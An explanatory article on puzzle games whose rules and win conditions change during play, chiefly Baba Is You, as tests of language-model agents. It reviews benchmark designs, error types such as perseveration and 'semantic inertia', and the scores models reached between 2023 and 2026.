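# Games that change their rules and win conditions as tests of language-model agents

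## How a game can change its own rules and win condition

A win condition is the rule that determines which state of a game counts as winning at a given moment. In chess it is always checkmate, but in a few games the rules, sometimes including the win condition, change during play. Researchers use these games to test language-model agents. Such an agent combines a large language model with a harness. The model is a program that has learned from text to read a situation and write out a next step, and the harness is the software that gives the model observations, tools and memory and carries out its moves. When the win condition changes, the agent may switch to the new objective or continue with the strategy that used to work.

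Older test environments mostly could not show the difference. In the MIT thesis *Baba is AI*, Jens (2023) objected that they used fixed rules and so did not test whether agents could understand and manipulate rules, a skill they will need in the real world. Jens used Baba Is You, a puzzle game that the Finnish developer Arvi Teikari released in 2019. Several later studies of language models use the same game.

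### Objects, word blocks and sentences

Baba Is You takes place on a square grid that holds objects (a white creature named Baba, walls, rocks, flags) and word blocks, each showing one word. The player moves one cell at a time and can push the word blocks. When blocks line up to form a valid sentence, that sentence becomes an active rule. The rule stops applying as soon as a push moves one of its blocks out of line.

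Abel and Hendrickson (2024), in *Baba Is Universal*, a study of the game's computational complexity, give the grammar. The game reads sentences from left to right and from top to bottom. Most consist of a noun, the verb IS and an adjective:

- BABA IS YOU: the player's key presses move Baba.
- WALL IS STOP: nothing can move into a cell that holds a wall.
- ROCK IS PUSH: an object that moves into a rock pushes it along.
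- FLAG IS WIN: the player wins when an object under the player's control shares a cell with a flag.

A rule can pair any noun with any adjective, and objects have no properties of their own. For example, if the board doesn't contain the rule WALL IS STOP, Baba can walk through walls.

Newcomers to *Baba Is You* easily confuse an object with the word for it. *Baba is Eval* (2025), a project that connects the game to a language model, prints each board as a text grid in which a wall appears as "wall" and the block with the word on it appears as "text_wall". Pushing the block moves the word but doesn't move any walls.

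One push can break a rule and make another. In *Baba is You is Undecidable*, Geller (2022) shows Baba pushing two adjacent blocks, BANANA and BABA, one cell to the right. BANANA replaces BABA in the sentence BABA IS YOU, so the next key press moves a banana. The level printed in *Baba is Eval* has a similar arrangement that can change the win condition. FLAG is the first word of FLAG IS DEFEAT (DEFEAT destroys a player-controlled object on contact), CRAB is to its left, and an IS WIN with no subject is one column to its right. A single push to the right forms CRAB IS DEFEAT and FLAG IS WIN, so the flag changes from a hazard into the goal.

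### The level "Where do I go?"

In the game's second level, Baba starts inside a walled room. The blocks WALL, IS and STOP are lined up in the same room, so Baba can't walk through the walls. The blocks that could form a win condition are elsewhere and not lined up, so the level has no win condition yet, and walking onto the flag would do nothing.

AppUnwrapper's walkthrough *Baba is You* (2019) explains that Baba can get out by pushing any one of the three blocks out of the sentence, so that the walls no longer block the way. Baba can then leave the room, line up the blocks to read FLAG IS WIN, and step onto the flag.

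Besides that obvious solution, Migdał and Grabowski point out another in *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, which is to form WALL IS WIN and walk onto a wall. This only works once WALL IS STOP is gone, because Baba must share a cell with the winning object to win, and STOP keeps Baba out of the wall's cell. Moving the WALL block from the old sentence to the new one both removes WALL IS STOP and helps form WALL IS WIN.

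PC Gamer's *Baba is You review* describes a third solution for the same layout. The sentence BABA IS YOU runs vertically, and its BABA block can also serve as the first word of a horizontal BABA IS WIN. Baba is then both the player and the goal, so the level ends immediately. If the player breaks BABA IS YOU in the attempt, they control nothing and must undo the move or restart.

### Board position and active rules

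In this level, let x be the board position, meaning the cells that Baba, the walls, the flag and the other objects occupy, and let r be the set of active rules. The full state of the game is the pair (x, r), and a move takes it to a pair (x′, r′). A step across open floor changes only x, while a step that pushes STOP out of line changes both x and r.

The active rules matter in two ways. They determine what a move does, since the same step to the left succeeds or fails depending on whether WALL IS STOP is in r. They also determine the set of winning positions, W(r). The player wins when x belongs to W(r). In "Where do I go?", with BABA IS YOU in force throughout:

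- at the start, W(r) is empty;
- with FLAG IS WIN, W(r) contains the positions in which Baba is on the flag;
- with WALL IS WIN, it contains the positions in which Baba is on any wall tile;
- with BABA IS WIN, it contains every position that has Baba in it.

A policy is a procedure for choosing moves. Suppose Baba is on a cell with the flag directly to the right and a passable wall directly to the left. The winning move is right under FLAG IS WIN and left under WALL IS WIN, but x is the same in both cases, so a policy that depends only on x steps right with the same probability p in both. It wins on that move with probability p under FLAG IS WIN and at most 1 − p under WALL IS WIN, which averages to at most one half. A policy that also uses r can win both times. Being better at navigating the board does not help, because x does not include the rule.

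An x-only policy can still win by luck. For example, a fixed route that crosses the flag and later a wall wins under either rule. Such a route is short on a small board with two or three candidate goals. A win alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent followed the rule, and the path it took is better evidence.

The argument depends on leaving the word blocks out of x. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, describe the game in nearly the same terms, with a grid state, a set of active rules and a transition function that depends on those rules. Their grid state includes the blocks, however, and anyone who sees the blocks can work out the rules. In Baba Is You the agent normally does have r in view. Whether it reads r again after a change, and acts on what it reads, is a separate matter. (A full simulation would also have to record where the loose blocks lie, since they decide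 which rules a push can make next. The argument about W does not need them.)

### Who makes the change, how it shows and what it alters

Rule changes differ in ways that decide what a test can show.

Either the agent or the environment can change the rules. When Baba pushes STOP out of line, the player makes the change. Geller built a level in which the environment makes it, as part of a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every level of a slightly extended version of the game, whether it can be won. After the player presses a kind of button, a car starts to move by itself. It breaks one sentence and forms BABA IS NOT YOU, whatever key the player presses. The player regains control of Baba only after a dog, also moving by itself, has walked down a strip and back and pushed the car to its old place. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, *Delays in Reinforcement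 Learning* (2023) calls a change passive if it happens regardless of the agent's actions and active if the agent may affect it. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a hybrid class, and the car arguably belongs there, since the player sets it off.

A change may also be announced or silent. The agent is told of an announced change or can read it off the board, as it can with every sentence in Baba Is You. A silent change shows only in the results of the agent's actions. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on silent changes. The agent handles a series of cases, each a list of numerical fields, and picks one of four actions for each. A hidden rule determines which fields matter and in which direction. Partway through, the rule replaces one relevant field with another and reverses the effect of a third. The agent isn't told, but it can find out from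 falling scores or by running test cases of its own.

Finally, a change may affect the win condition, or it may affect only what actions do. *EvoBelief* (2026) gives a clear example of the second kind in MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds. The agent must unlock a door to reach a target box in the far room, and there are three keys. For the first 20 episodes only the blue key opens the door, and for the next 20 only the green one does. The red key, which matches the door's colour, never works. The box remains the goal throughout, so after the switch the agent needs to update only its belief about which key works. In the notation above, the switch changes the effect of a move but leaves W the same.

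The distinctions are independent of one another, and some changes fall on both sides of the last one:

| Change | Made by | Announced or silent | Alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baba breaks WALL IS STOP | agent | announced | means |
| Baba moves the WALL block from WALL IS STOP into WALL IS WIN | agent | announced | means and win condition |
| The car in Geller's level forms BABA IS NOT YOU | environment | announced | means and win condition: the keys no longer move Baba, and Baba can no longer win |
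| The working key switches in *EvoBelief* | environment | silent | means |
| An experimenter switches the correct rule in a card-sorting test | environment | silent | win condition |

Interpreting the results depends most on who makes the change. An agent that deliberately forms WALL IS WIN already knows the rule has changed, so its success in then walking to a wall is little evidence that it would notice a change it had not made. Failure is also hard to interpret, because an agent that never forms the sentence may be poor at planning pushes but good at tracking goals. However, a player who breaks up BABA IS YOU by mistake does have to notice the change, because they did not plan it.

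Announced and silent changes call for different abilities. After an announced change, the agent needs to look again and believe what it reads. After a silent one, r is a hidden part of the state. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* states the general result that a problem whose rewards or dynamics vary over time is equivalent to a fixed problem with a variable the agent cannot observe. The agent has to infer that variable from its past moves and their results, most of which may date from before the change. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of agents that adapt through their context rather than through retraining, locates the difficulty in this old evidence, which helps as long as it describes the current situation and does harm when it ties the agent to a past one. The survey adds that if the experimenter clears the agent's history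 at the moment of change, the test measures how fast the agent picks up a new task but not how much the old one interferes. Giving an agent a fresh level with different rules has the same limitation.

A good score supports different conclusions depending on whether the game changed the means of winning or the win condition itself. An agent that copes with the key switch has updated its understanding of how the world works while pursuing the same goal. It may or may not be able to drop a goal that no longer counts. The most direct test of that ability is to have the environment change the win condition, with an announcement if the aim is to test whether the agent can read the new condition, or without one if the aim is to test whether it can infer it.

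### Habitual strategies and perseverative errors

A habitual strategy is one that worked before the change or that training made the agent's default. Trying the blue key in episode 21 is habitual because it worked in the previous 20 episodes. A default from training can appear without any earlier episodes. Xu and colleagues use the term "semantic inertia" for when associations a model learned in training override rules stated in the task. For example, a model might treat a wall as an obstacle even though the board contains the rule WALL IS YOU. A model could make the same mistake with a flag, since a flag is the goal in many games.

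A perseverative error is a mistake made by applying a rule that has already been replaced. An agent makes one if it still walks to the flag after WALL IS WIN replaces FLAG IS WIN. If the board showed WALL IS WIN from the start, walking to the flag is an error of habit, not a perseverative one, because no rule was replaced.

A move can count as one of these errors only if the old and new rules require different moves at that moment. Otherwise, we can't tell which rule the agent applied. The first error after a silent change is unavoidable, because the agent in episode 21 can't know that the blue key has stopped working until it tries the lock. Only repeating the error after that failure counts against it. Run and Ding define recovery time as the number of steps after a change until the agent's average score, over a short window, climbs back to a chosen fraction of what the best policy would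 earn. A long recovery time does not prove perseveration, because the agent may have kept trying the blue key, or it may have given up on blue at once and then wasted its attempts on the red decoy.

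## Written plans and programs for boards whose rules must be rearranged

In the early tests of language models on Baba Is You, the model received the starting board and wrote out a whole solution, as a list of steps or as a program, instead of playing move by move. Every rule change in such a solution is agent-made. The model gets x and r only once, at the start, so it has to predict every later pair, including the effect of each rule change.

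Most of these scores come from 2024 and early 2025 and are now out of date. The best agents that Migdał and Grabowski tested in 2026, which could try moves and look at the results, solved 13 of the 14 levels in the game's second stage. The mistakes behind the older, low scores suggest several explanations other than a failure to follow the win condition.

### Plans made of goto, make and break

A year after Jens's thesis, Cloos, Jens and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Baba Is AI*, tested language models on a simplified version of the game. In this version a sentence has to run horizontally, and the only properties are YOU, WIN and STOP. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model saw a picture of the starting board and had to write a plan from three kinds of step:

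- `goto[door]`: walk to the door.
- `make[door is win]`: line up the blocks for that sentence.
- `break[wall is stop]`: push a block out of that sentence.

The plan leaves out the individual moves. For example, if a solid wall separates Baba from a door and no win rule is active, the right plan is `break[wall is stop], make[door is win], goto[door]`.

The prompt contained ten example pictures with their winning plans. The model first explained how to get from each picture to its plan, then wrote a general algorithm and applied it to a new board. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the stored plan exactly. The team collected five answers for each test board and ran the procedure with five random seeds, each with its own examples and boards.

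The simplest boards need no rule change. A win rule is already active, and the plan is a single `goto`. What makes them difficult is distractors, which the team added in five settings:

1. no distractor;
2. a second object;
3. a loose noun block;
4. a second object and a loose noun block;
5. a second object and a second win rule, which is active but names something that isn't on the board.

In the last setting, for example, DOOR IS WIN and BALL IS WIN may both apply on a board that has a ball but no door, so the right plan is `goto[ball]`. GPT-4o made no mistakes in the first four settings, but all three models did worse in the fifth.

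Of all the tests in which a model writes a whole plan, this one comes closest to testing the win rule alone. The model only has to name the right object, without pushing anything or finding a route. With two objects on the board, a model that ignored the rule would name the right one about half the time, but GPT-4o named it every time. So by 2024 GPT-4o could read the current win condition from a picture and act on it. However, the condition changed only between boards, never during play.

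The error that Cloos and colleagues print in full came from misreading the board, although the drop in the fifth setting looks like trouble with the win rule. DOOR IS WIN and BALL IS WIN were both active, and the board had a door but no ball. GPT-4o listed both rules correctly, but then reported a blue ball that did not exist, wrongly decided that a key blocked the way to the door, and answered `goto[ball]`. That plan would have won on the board GPT-4o described. Cloos and colleagues list imaginary objects and imaginary obstacles as common types of mistake.

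The team also repeated the five settings on boards with a wall down the middle. The blocks WALL, IS and STOP were present but not lined up, so Baba could walk through the wall and the task stayed the same. Average accuracy still fell for all three models. The team attributes the drop to the extra distractors. The models could also have learned in training to treat every wall as an obstacle, which would lead them to add a step to deal with it. The reported accuracies do not separate the two explanations.

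The next test required rule changes. The examples now covered three types of plan: `goto` alone, `make` then `goto`, and `break` then `goto`. The test boards needed all three steps in one plan, and all three models scored low. Cloos and colleagues conclude that the models could not combine rule changes they had seen separately. However, accuracy also stayed low when they rotated the types so that a different one was missing from the examples each time. One rotation presumably tested `goto` alone, which requires no combining and which GPT-4o had written perfectly when the examples contained it. The models may have copied the form of the example plans, which would also be a habitual strategy, but one that the prompt created.

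The hardest boards look similar and contain the same objects, but each has a different solution. On one, the player has to break WALL IS STOP, form WALL IS WIN and walk to a wall. On another, WALL IS STOP sits in a corner where no push can break it, and Baba can't leave the room on the left. The player has to replace BABA IS YOU with KEY IS YOU, which gives control of a key on the far side of the wall, and then use the key to form DOOR IS WIN and reach the door.

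Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 20.0 percent on these boards, GPT-4o 17.33 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 14.67 percent. Each model gave 75 answers (five for each of five seeds on three boards), of which 15, 13 and 11 respectively were correct. The ranking therefore depends on differences of only two answers, and each model's standard deviation (between 20 and 30 points) is larger than its average score.

Exact matching may also have rejected plans that would have won. According to the prompt, every board has a unique winning plan, and the scoring compares the text without carrying the plan out. For example, if the board whose solution is WALL IS WIN has only one WALL block, the one in WALL IS STOP, as in "Where do I go?", a model might write just `make[wall is win], goto[wall]`. This plan works but scores zero because it lacks the `break` step. The problem disappears when models play the puzzles move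 by move, as in the game benchmark *BALROG* (2024), because an agent then gets credit for any route that wins.

Checking whether each plan is internally consistent would be more informative than exact matching, which gives zero to both of the following plans. A model that writes `make[wall is win]` and then `goto[door]` has changed the win condition but continued to pursue a different goal. A model that writes `make[wall is win], goto[wall]` on a board where the WALL block is out of reach has kept track of the goal but misjudged which pushes are possible.

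### Reasoning graded in four stages

In *BABA IS LLM*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, van Wetten (2025) looked for the point at which a solution goes wrong. Six models took part: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and four smaller open models (Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, OLMo 7B and OLMo 13B). They had to solve 14 small levels, and van Wetten graded each answer by hand in four stages:

1. Interpretation: the model lists the objects, word blocks and active rules.
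2. Problem statement: it names the goal and whatever stands in the way.
3. Solution: it describes in words how to solve the level.
4. Actions: it turns the solution into steps on the grid.

Each stage has its own error categories, including hallucination and errors carried over from an earlier stage. In one second-stage error, the model assumes out of habit that a flag is the goal, although the board has no active FLAG IS WIN rule. The counts combine this error with other wrong assumptions, so they do not show how often it happened.

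The models received each level as a grid of characters. Capital letters stood for noun blocks, digits for IS and the properties, and small letters for objects, so "B12" meant BABA IS YOU and "b" meant Baba. The simplest of three prompts explained the game and the symbols, the second added a list of the active rules, and the third also described four possible actions (move to something, break a rule, make a rule, push). Van Wetten ran each prompt five times and accepted a solution if it came up at least three times.

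With the simple prompt, most answers failed at the first stage. The models could not reliably find the active rules, and even GPT-4o often missed sentences that run vertically. Once the prompt listed the rules, GPT-4o was fairly good at stating the problem and describing a solution. Its actions were worse, and often did not match the solution it had just written. Part of the original failure therefore lay in reading the board and part in planning on the grid. (GPT-4o may have had an advantage, since van Wetten developed the prompts by trying them out on it.)

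Describing the actions also changed the answers. Gemini 1.5 Flash rarely proposed breaking a rule, but did so more often when the prompt listed this as a possible action. A missing `break` step may mean only that the model did not consider the option. Mixtral 8x7B did not use `break` properly even when the prompt offered it, and tended to propose a new rule where it should have removed an old one. It also repeatedly stated that rules already in force had yet to be made, even though the prompt listed them. This looks more like a failure to keep track of which rules are in force.

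In two of the levels, obstacles block the way to the flag, and the player can't break the rule that makes them solid because of where its blocks are. The player must instead take control of another object in one level and create a new win condition in the other. For both, GPT-4o wrongly proposed breaking the rule that makes the obstacles solid and walking to the flag.

This could be a habitual strategy, with GPT-4o keeping the flag as the goal when it should have made a new one. But if GPT-4o wrongly treated the rule as breakable, going for the flag was a sensible plan. Van Wetten favours the second explanation because all the models were poor at working out actions on the grid and GPT-4o seemed to ignore the position of the blocks.

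Gemini 1.5 Flash once proposed changing the win condition when it could have won by reaching the flag. In level 12, hot lava lies between Baba and the flag, and the rule BABA IS MELT means that the lava would destroy Baba. The player can break this rule and then either walk to the flag or use the blocks to form BABA IS WIN. Gemini proposed breaking the rule and forming LAVA IS MELT, which makes the lava destroy itself because it is now both hot and meltable. It then proposed breaking LAVA IS MELT too and forming BABA IS WIN. So at least one model of that generation could treat the win condition as something to change. Van Wetten accepted the solution, although it would have failed an exact comparison with the obvious plan.

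#### Words and the things they stand for

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "The flag is red" uses the word "flag" to talk about a flag, while "'Flag' has four letters" mentions it to talk about the word itself. In Baba Is You, the word blocks are the mentioned words, so under the rule FLAG IS WIN, reaching the block labeled FLAG does not win the level.

Some of the smaller models noticed that a win rule existed but misunderstood what it referred to. Both OLMo models often mistook the WIN block for the place they had to reach, and Mistral 7B often suggested walking to the sentences in order to win.

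The opposite mistake is to identify the win condition correctly but assume that an object is on the board because a rule mentions it. FLAG IS WIN is active in levels 4 and 5, but neither board has a flag. In level 4 the player has to create one by forming ROCK IS FLAG, which turns the rock into a flag. Most models assumed that a flag was already there. GPT-4o, for example, planned to make the rock pushable, move it aside and continue to the nonexistent flag. The imaginary ball in the test by Cloos and colleagues is a similar error, since that board contained the rule BALL IS WIN.

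#### Fine-tuning on the game

Van Wetten also fine-tuned Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B on 10,500 general reasoning problems, 289 questions about the game's mechanics and 15 levels with solutions. Mistral 7B became better at identifying objects and word blocks, and OLMo 7B became better at stating the problem, but neither became clearly better at solving levels. Because the data included only 15 worked solutions, this is weak evidence about what more training could do.

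### Programs that choose the moves

Working out every push in advance is hard, and a program can do some of that work. In *From Code to Play*, Eberhardinger, Goodman and colleagues (2024) asked models to write a Python function that takes the current state of a level and returns a direction or the command to wait. The prompt briefly described the game and gave the starting state as text. The harness ran the function for up to 100 moves without calling the model, then added the outcome to the next prompt, together with the moves made or any error message, so that the model could improve its program.

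The function runs again before every move, so it can check each time which object is the goal. A function that always heads for the flag uses only x, while one that first looks up the sentence ending in IS WIN also uses r. Readers can see this difference in the code, so programs are better evidence about the win condition than lists of moves. But the published scores record only whether a program won.

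The test used ten demo levels, with ten trials per level for each of 11 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved eight levels at least once and o1-mini solved seven, while the other models solved between three and six. Most models could deal with rules that were already on the board. Creating rules was much harder:

- Levels 3 and 5 require a new rule, and no model solved either of them.
- Level 2 also requires a new rule. Four models solved it, and the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded in five of its ten trials.
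- Levels 6, 9 and 10 involve breaking a rule. Two or three models solved each of them, mostly in just one or two trials.

Level 8 is an exception. Eberhardinger and colleagues list it among the levels about breaking rules, yet all 11 models solved it, and the best programs needed only five moves. A program heading straight for the goal may push a block out of line on the way, which would break the rule even if the program never checked for it.

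The failures are no easier to interpret, because a function could look up the win rule correctly at every step and still fail to move the blocks into place. To form a sentence, a program has to get behind each block and push it into the right cell without jamming it against an edge. Eberhardinger and colleagues also warn that ten trials are few, and that the success rates on the rarely solved levels may be partly due to chance.

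### The same boards answered with moves and with programs

If weak planning explains many of the failures, the same model should do much better on the same boards when code does the planning. The results of Xu and colleagues allow this comparison, and they include newer models. Their benchmark, BabaBench, has three groups of boards:

- Expected rules, such as WALL IS STOP. These boards are a control for ordinary planning.
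- Contradictory rules, such as LAVA IS SAFE or WALL IS YOU, which conflict with what the words normally suggest.
- Changing rules. The player may have to form WALL IS PASS to escape from a room and later break it to block a pursuer.

The model either lists all its moves in advance or writes a Python script that solves the level. When it has to list moves, the prompt shows the board as text characters and includes the active rules, so the model doesn't need to find them. The table shows the percentage of boards solved.

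| Solver and form of answer | Expected rules | Contradictory rules | Changing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, moves | 57.8 | 13.3 | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, script | 68.9 | 31.1 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, moves | 62.2 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, script | 71.1 | 31.1 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, moves | 13.3 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, script | 62.2 | 53.3 | 42.0 |
| People, after a tutorial video | 95.6 | 82.2 | 78.0 |

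When Claude and Gemini wrote moves, their scores fell from around 60 percent on the expected rules to 13.3 percent on the contradictory ones. People's scores fell by only about 13 points. Xu and colleagues interpret the models' drop as evidence of semantic inertia. The results on the expected rules make this more convincing than a low score alone would, because they show that Claude and Gemini could plan a route on most ordinary boards.

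The results for Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, complicate that explanation. On the contradictory boards it solved 6.7 percent with moves and 53.3 percent with a script. Qwen must have been able to take in the rules, because it did far better on the same kind of board in code. A script can test many moves before it returns a route, whereas a list of moves has to be right the first time. Xu and colleagues offer another explanation, that code strips words such as "wall" of their usual associations. Both effects could contribute, and the comparison does not separate them.

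A second comparison points more clearly to planning. In TheoryCoder, the model writes code that simulates the game, and a conventional search algorithm uses the simulation to find the moves. With one attempt at the code, GPT-4o solved 13.3 percent of the contradictory boards. When it could run and correct the code, it solved 53.3 percent. It wrote code in both cases, so the form of the answer cannot explain the gain.

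Some failures have causes unrelated to rules or planning. DeepSeek-v3.2 also solved 13.3 percent of the contradictory boards with moves, but on that group its reasoning ran up against the limit of 16,000 tokens, the small units of text a model reads and writes. A model that runs out of tokens scores zero, just like one that walks to the wrong object. In addition, the key in one of the printed prompts for writing a simulation labels capital letters as objects and small letters as "icons/text blocks", while the map below it uses capitals for word blocks and small letters for objects. A model that follows the key could confuse word blocks with objects even if it understands the game.

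Xu and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write the simulation. They used about 600 pairs of examples, each showing the same board under two contradictory rules, so the model could not work out which code to write from the board alone. With a search algorithm choosing the moves, this model solved 75.6 percent of the contradictory boards and 62.0 percent of those with changing rules. A version with ordinary fine-tuning solved 60.0 and 48.0 percent. Since both versions used the same kind of search, the improvement is good evidence that the model trained on pairs followed the stated rules more closely. Its lead over Claude and Gemini is less informative, because neither was trained on BabaBench.

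To remove route planning, Xu and colleagues tested single moves. They prepared 45 situations in which the correct move under the active rules differs from the one suggested by the usual associations. They then subtracted the probability that a model gave to the habitual move from the probability it gave to the correct one, so a negative score means the model favored the habitual move. When the prompt stated the rules in ordinary language, Llama-3 scored −0.10 with 1 billion parameters and −0.18 with 70 billion, so the larger model was more prone to habit. When the prompt stated the rules as code, the scores rose to 0.09 and 0.29, and the larger model was less prone to habit than the smaller one.

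This measure gives more direct evidence of habit than any score for a complete solution, but the best result in ordinary language, 0.48, came from the smallest Qwen model, with only 0.6 billion parameters. That model is unlikely to be the best at following unusual rules, so the measure may partly reflect something else, such as a preference for certain moves.

Xu and colleagues' examples of unusual rules change what blocks the way, what is dangerous or which object the player controls, but none makes a different object the goal. In one printed response, to a board where ROCK IS YOU had replaced BABA IS YOU, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "The win condition FLAG IS WIN hasn't changed, but the agent has", and concluded that the rock now had to reach the flag.

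## Move-by-move play of Baba Is You, from 2024 to 2026

An agent that plays move by move makes one move or a string of moves, sees the new board and decides again, so it doesn't have to work out a whole solution in advance. A misjudged push then wastes a few moves instead of losing the level, and the agent can reread the active rules after every change.

Scores in move-by-move play have risen quickly. In 2024 the best model won fewer than half of its runs on small puzzles based on Baba Is You. In July 2025 Claude Sonnet 4 could reliably finish only the first level of the game itself. By August 2026 four models had solved 22 of the 23 levels in the first two stages.

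### Forty small puzzles with the rules listed

*BALROG* tests models on six games, including the simplified version of Baba Is You that Cloos and colleagues built. This version has 40 puzzles, and each model plays every puzzle five times. At each step the model receives the current observation and its recent history, up to 16 observations, and answers with one action: up, down, left, right or idle. A run scores 100 if the agent wins and 0 otherwise.

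A text wrapper describes the board in words, listing the active rules first and then the position of every object and word block relative to Baba. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026), which uses the same puzzles, includes a typical observation. The active rules are BALL IS WIN, WALL IS STOP and BABA IS YOU. A column of wall is four steps to Baba's right, with the ball just behind it. The blocks that spell WALL IS STOP are three rows up, with IS directly above Baba.

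The model replied that it needed to break WALL IS STOP to get through to the ball, and moved left. It had identified the goal and the obstacle correctly, but the move was slightly wasteful, because three steps straight up would have pushed IS out of the sentence. A model can understand the win condition and still waste moves or fail the level because it positions itself badly. The wrapper makes positioning harder by leaving out the edges of the grid, so the agent often can't tell whether a block has room to move.

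The agent gets more help with the rules. The prompt lists the active rules at every step and includes tips, one of which is that the solution sometimes involves "changing what counts as the win condition". The agent therefore doesn't need to find the active rules or discover that they can change, but it still has to decide which rules to change, carry out the pushes and walk to the right object.

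The 2024 models won fewer than half of their runs. Llama 3.2 90B won 43.9 percent, Llama 3.1 70B 40.0 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.5 percent and GPT-4o 33.7 percent. Claude 3.5 Haiku came last with 8.3 percent. The standard errors of the top scores are between three and five points, so the order of the leaders is uncertain. With a picture of the board added to the text, Llama 3.2 90B dropped to 21.9 percent and GPT-4o to 18.6 percent, while the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro changed little. The best models now score far higher than any of these.

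A total over the 40 puzzles also mixes tasks that require a rule change with tasks that don't. An agent that never touches a word block can still win puzzles where a win rule is already active and nothing blocks the way. *System1-Arena* (2026) reports results for individual puzzles. A system called Jev won two of six runs on two puzzles that only required walking to the goal, and none of twelve runs on four puzzles that required breaking WALL IS STOP. One would expect this pattern from a system that can follow a win rule but can't rearrange the board. But the sample is very small, and if two wins fell at random among the 18 runs, both would land on the walking puzzles about one time in ten.

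The public leaderboard's headline score is a poor guide to performance on Baba Is You because *BALROG* defines it as an average over all the environments. In the 2024 results, Llama 3.2 90B ranked first on the Baba puzzles but fourth overall, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked third on the puzzles but first overall.

### The first level that needs a win rule

*Orak* (2025), a benchmark built from various video games, gives partial credit on level 1 of the original game, "Where do I go?", which is set in a walled room. An agent scores 20 for breaking WALL IS STOP, 40 if it also forms a win rule, and 100 for winning. The prompt includes the map's size, each object's position and the active rules.

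Models that did not reason at length before answering typically scored exactly 20. They got the walls out of the way but did not form a win rule. OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which do reason first, averaged 73.3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only other model to score above 20. An average of 73.3 could come from two wins and one run that scored 20.

These partial scores give more information than a win rate. An agent stuck at 20 has no winning position to walk to, since W(r) stays empty until a win rule exists. It may have headed for the flag out of habit, without accounting for the missing win rule, or it may have tried to form FLAG IS WIN and failed to line up the blocks. *Orak* attributes the low scores largely to weak spatial reasoning, which favors the second explanation. A run that ended at 40 would be the most interesting, because the agent would have created a win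 condition and then not satisfied it. The averages don't show how many runs ended that way.

A month later, *Baba is Eval* connected Claude to the commercial game. Claude reliably solved level 0, where pressing "right" eight times wins. This shows almost nothing about whether Claude understood the rules, because the same moves win whatever the player believes about them. On later levels, Claude struggled with nearly everything. The developer lists problems with keeping track of the win condition, finding blocked paths, planning and recognizing a lost game, but gives no counts, so we can't tell whether losing track of the goal was a common or rare cause of failure.

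The project's video shows Claude finishing level 1, but the developer staged it. Claude had a move-for-move tutorial and gave sensible reasons for moves that someone else had chosen, so an agent's explanations don't necessarily show that it understood the win condition.

### The first stage in May 2026

*Baba is Agent* (2026) extended that project to all eight levels of the first stage. Eight models each played every level once, with a limit of 20 minutes. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all eight, GPT-5.5 seven and Claude Opus 4.7 five. The best open-weight model, GLM 5.1, solved four.

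| Level | What the solution involves | Models that solved it (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Baba Is You | walking right and pushing a rock along | 8 |
| 1, Where do I go? | breaking WALL IS STOP and forming a win rule | 7 |
| 2, Now what is this? | forming FLAG IS WIN on the same layout, where flags now serve as the walls | 7 |
| 3, Out of reach | sinking a rock in water and forming ROCK IS WIN; the flag is a decoy | 3 |
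| 4, Still out of reach | breaking SKULL IS DEFEAT to reach the flag | 3 |
| 5, Volcano | making the lava pushable | 2 |
| 6, Off limits | forming WALL IS YOU, because some walls are already past the skulls | 3 |
| 7, Grass yard | freeing the blocks FLAG and WIN from the grass and forming FLAG IS WIN | 1 |

Level 3 is the most directly relevant to the win condition. A player who assumes that the flag is the goal can't win, and the winning rule names an object that is usually an obstacle or a tool. Only GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 solved it.

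The recorded causes of failure don't show that the flag misled the other five models. GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 produced more than 32,000 tokens of reasoning in one go, which ended their runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus reached the time limit. They may have been trying to reach the flag when they stopped, or halfway to forming ROCK IS WIN. Level 7 has the same problem, since GPT-5.5 gave up, GLM 5.1 hit its output limit and most of the others ran out of time.

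The harness also did some of the tracking. One of its tools lists the active rules and the winning positions, W(r), and gives the shortest path to one of them if a path exists. After forming ROCK IS WIN, an agent could get its new destination and route from a single call to this tool, and win without connecting the new rule to a new destination on its own.

But the best agents did not use the tool much. Gemini 3.1 Pro called it seven times over the eight levels, so it won at least one level without it. MiniMax M2.7, which solved only level 0, called it 43 times. Knowing W(r) doesn't help an agent much if it can't work out how to make a winning position reachable.

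One run per level is also a small sample. GPT-5.5 gave up on "Grass yard" in May, but that July it solved the level in all three attempts on another test, BabaIsBench, which used a different interface and allowed an hour per attempt.

### BabaIsBench and its interface

Quesma publishes BabaIsBench as an open-source benchmark. To build it, Migdał and Grabowski extracted the levels and the logic from the original game and put them behind a text command:

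- `baba rrd` moves right, right and down, then lists what changed on the board.
- `baba undo 2` takes back the last two moves.
- `baba restart` returns to the start of the level and prints the full board.
- `baba show` prints the current board without making a move.

Because the game keeps its state between calls, an agent can try a single push and undo it, or send fifty moves at once and see only the final result. This is closer to how people play than writing a plan is, because people can also try a move and undo it.

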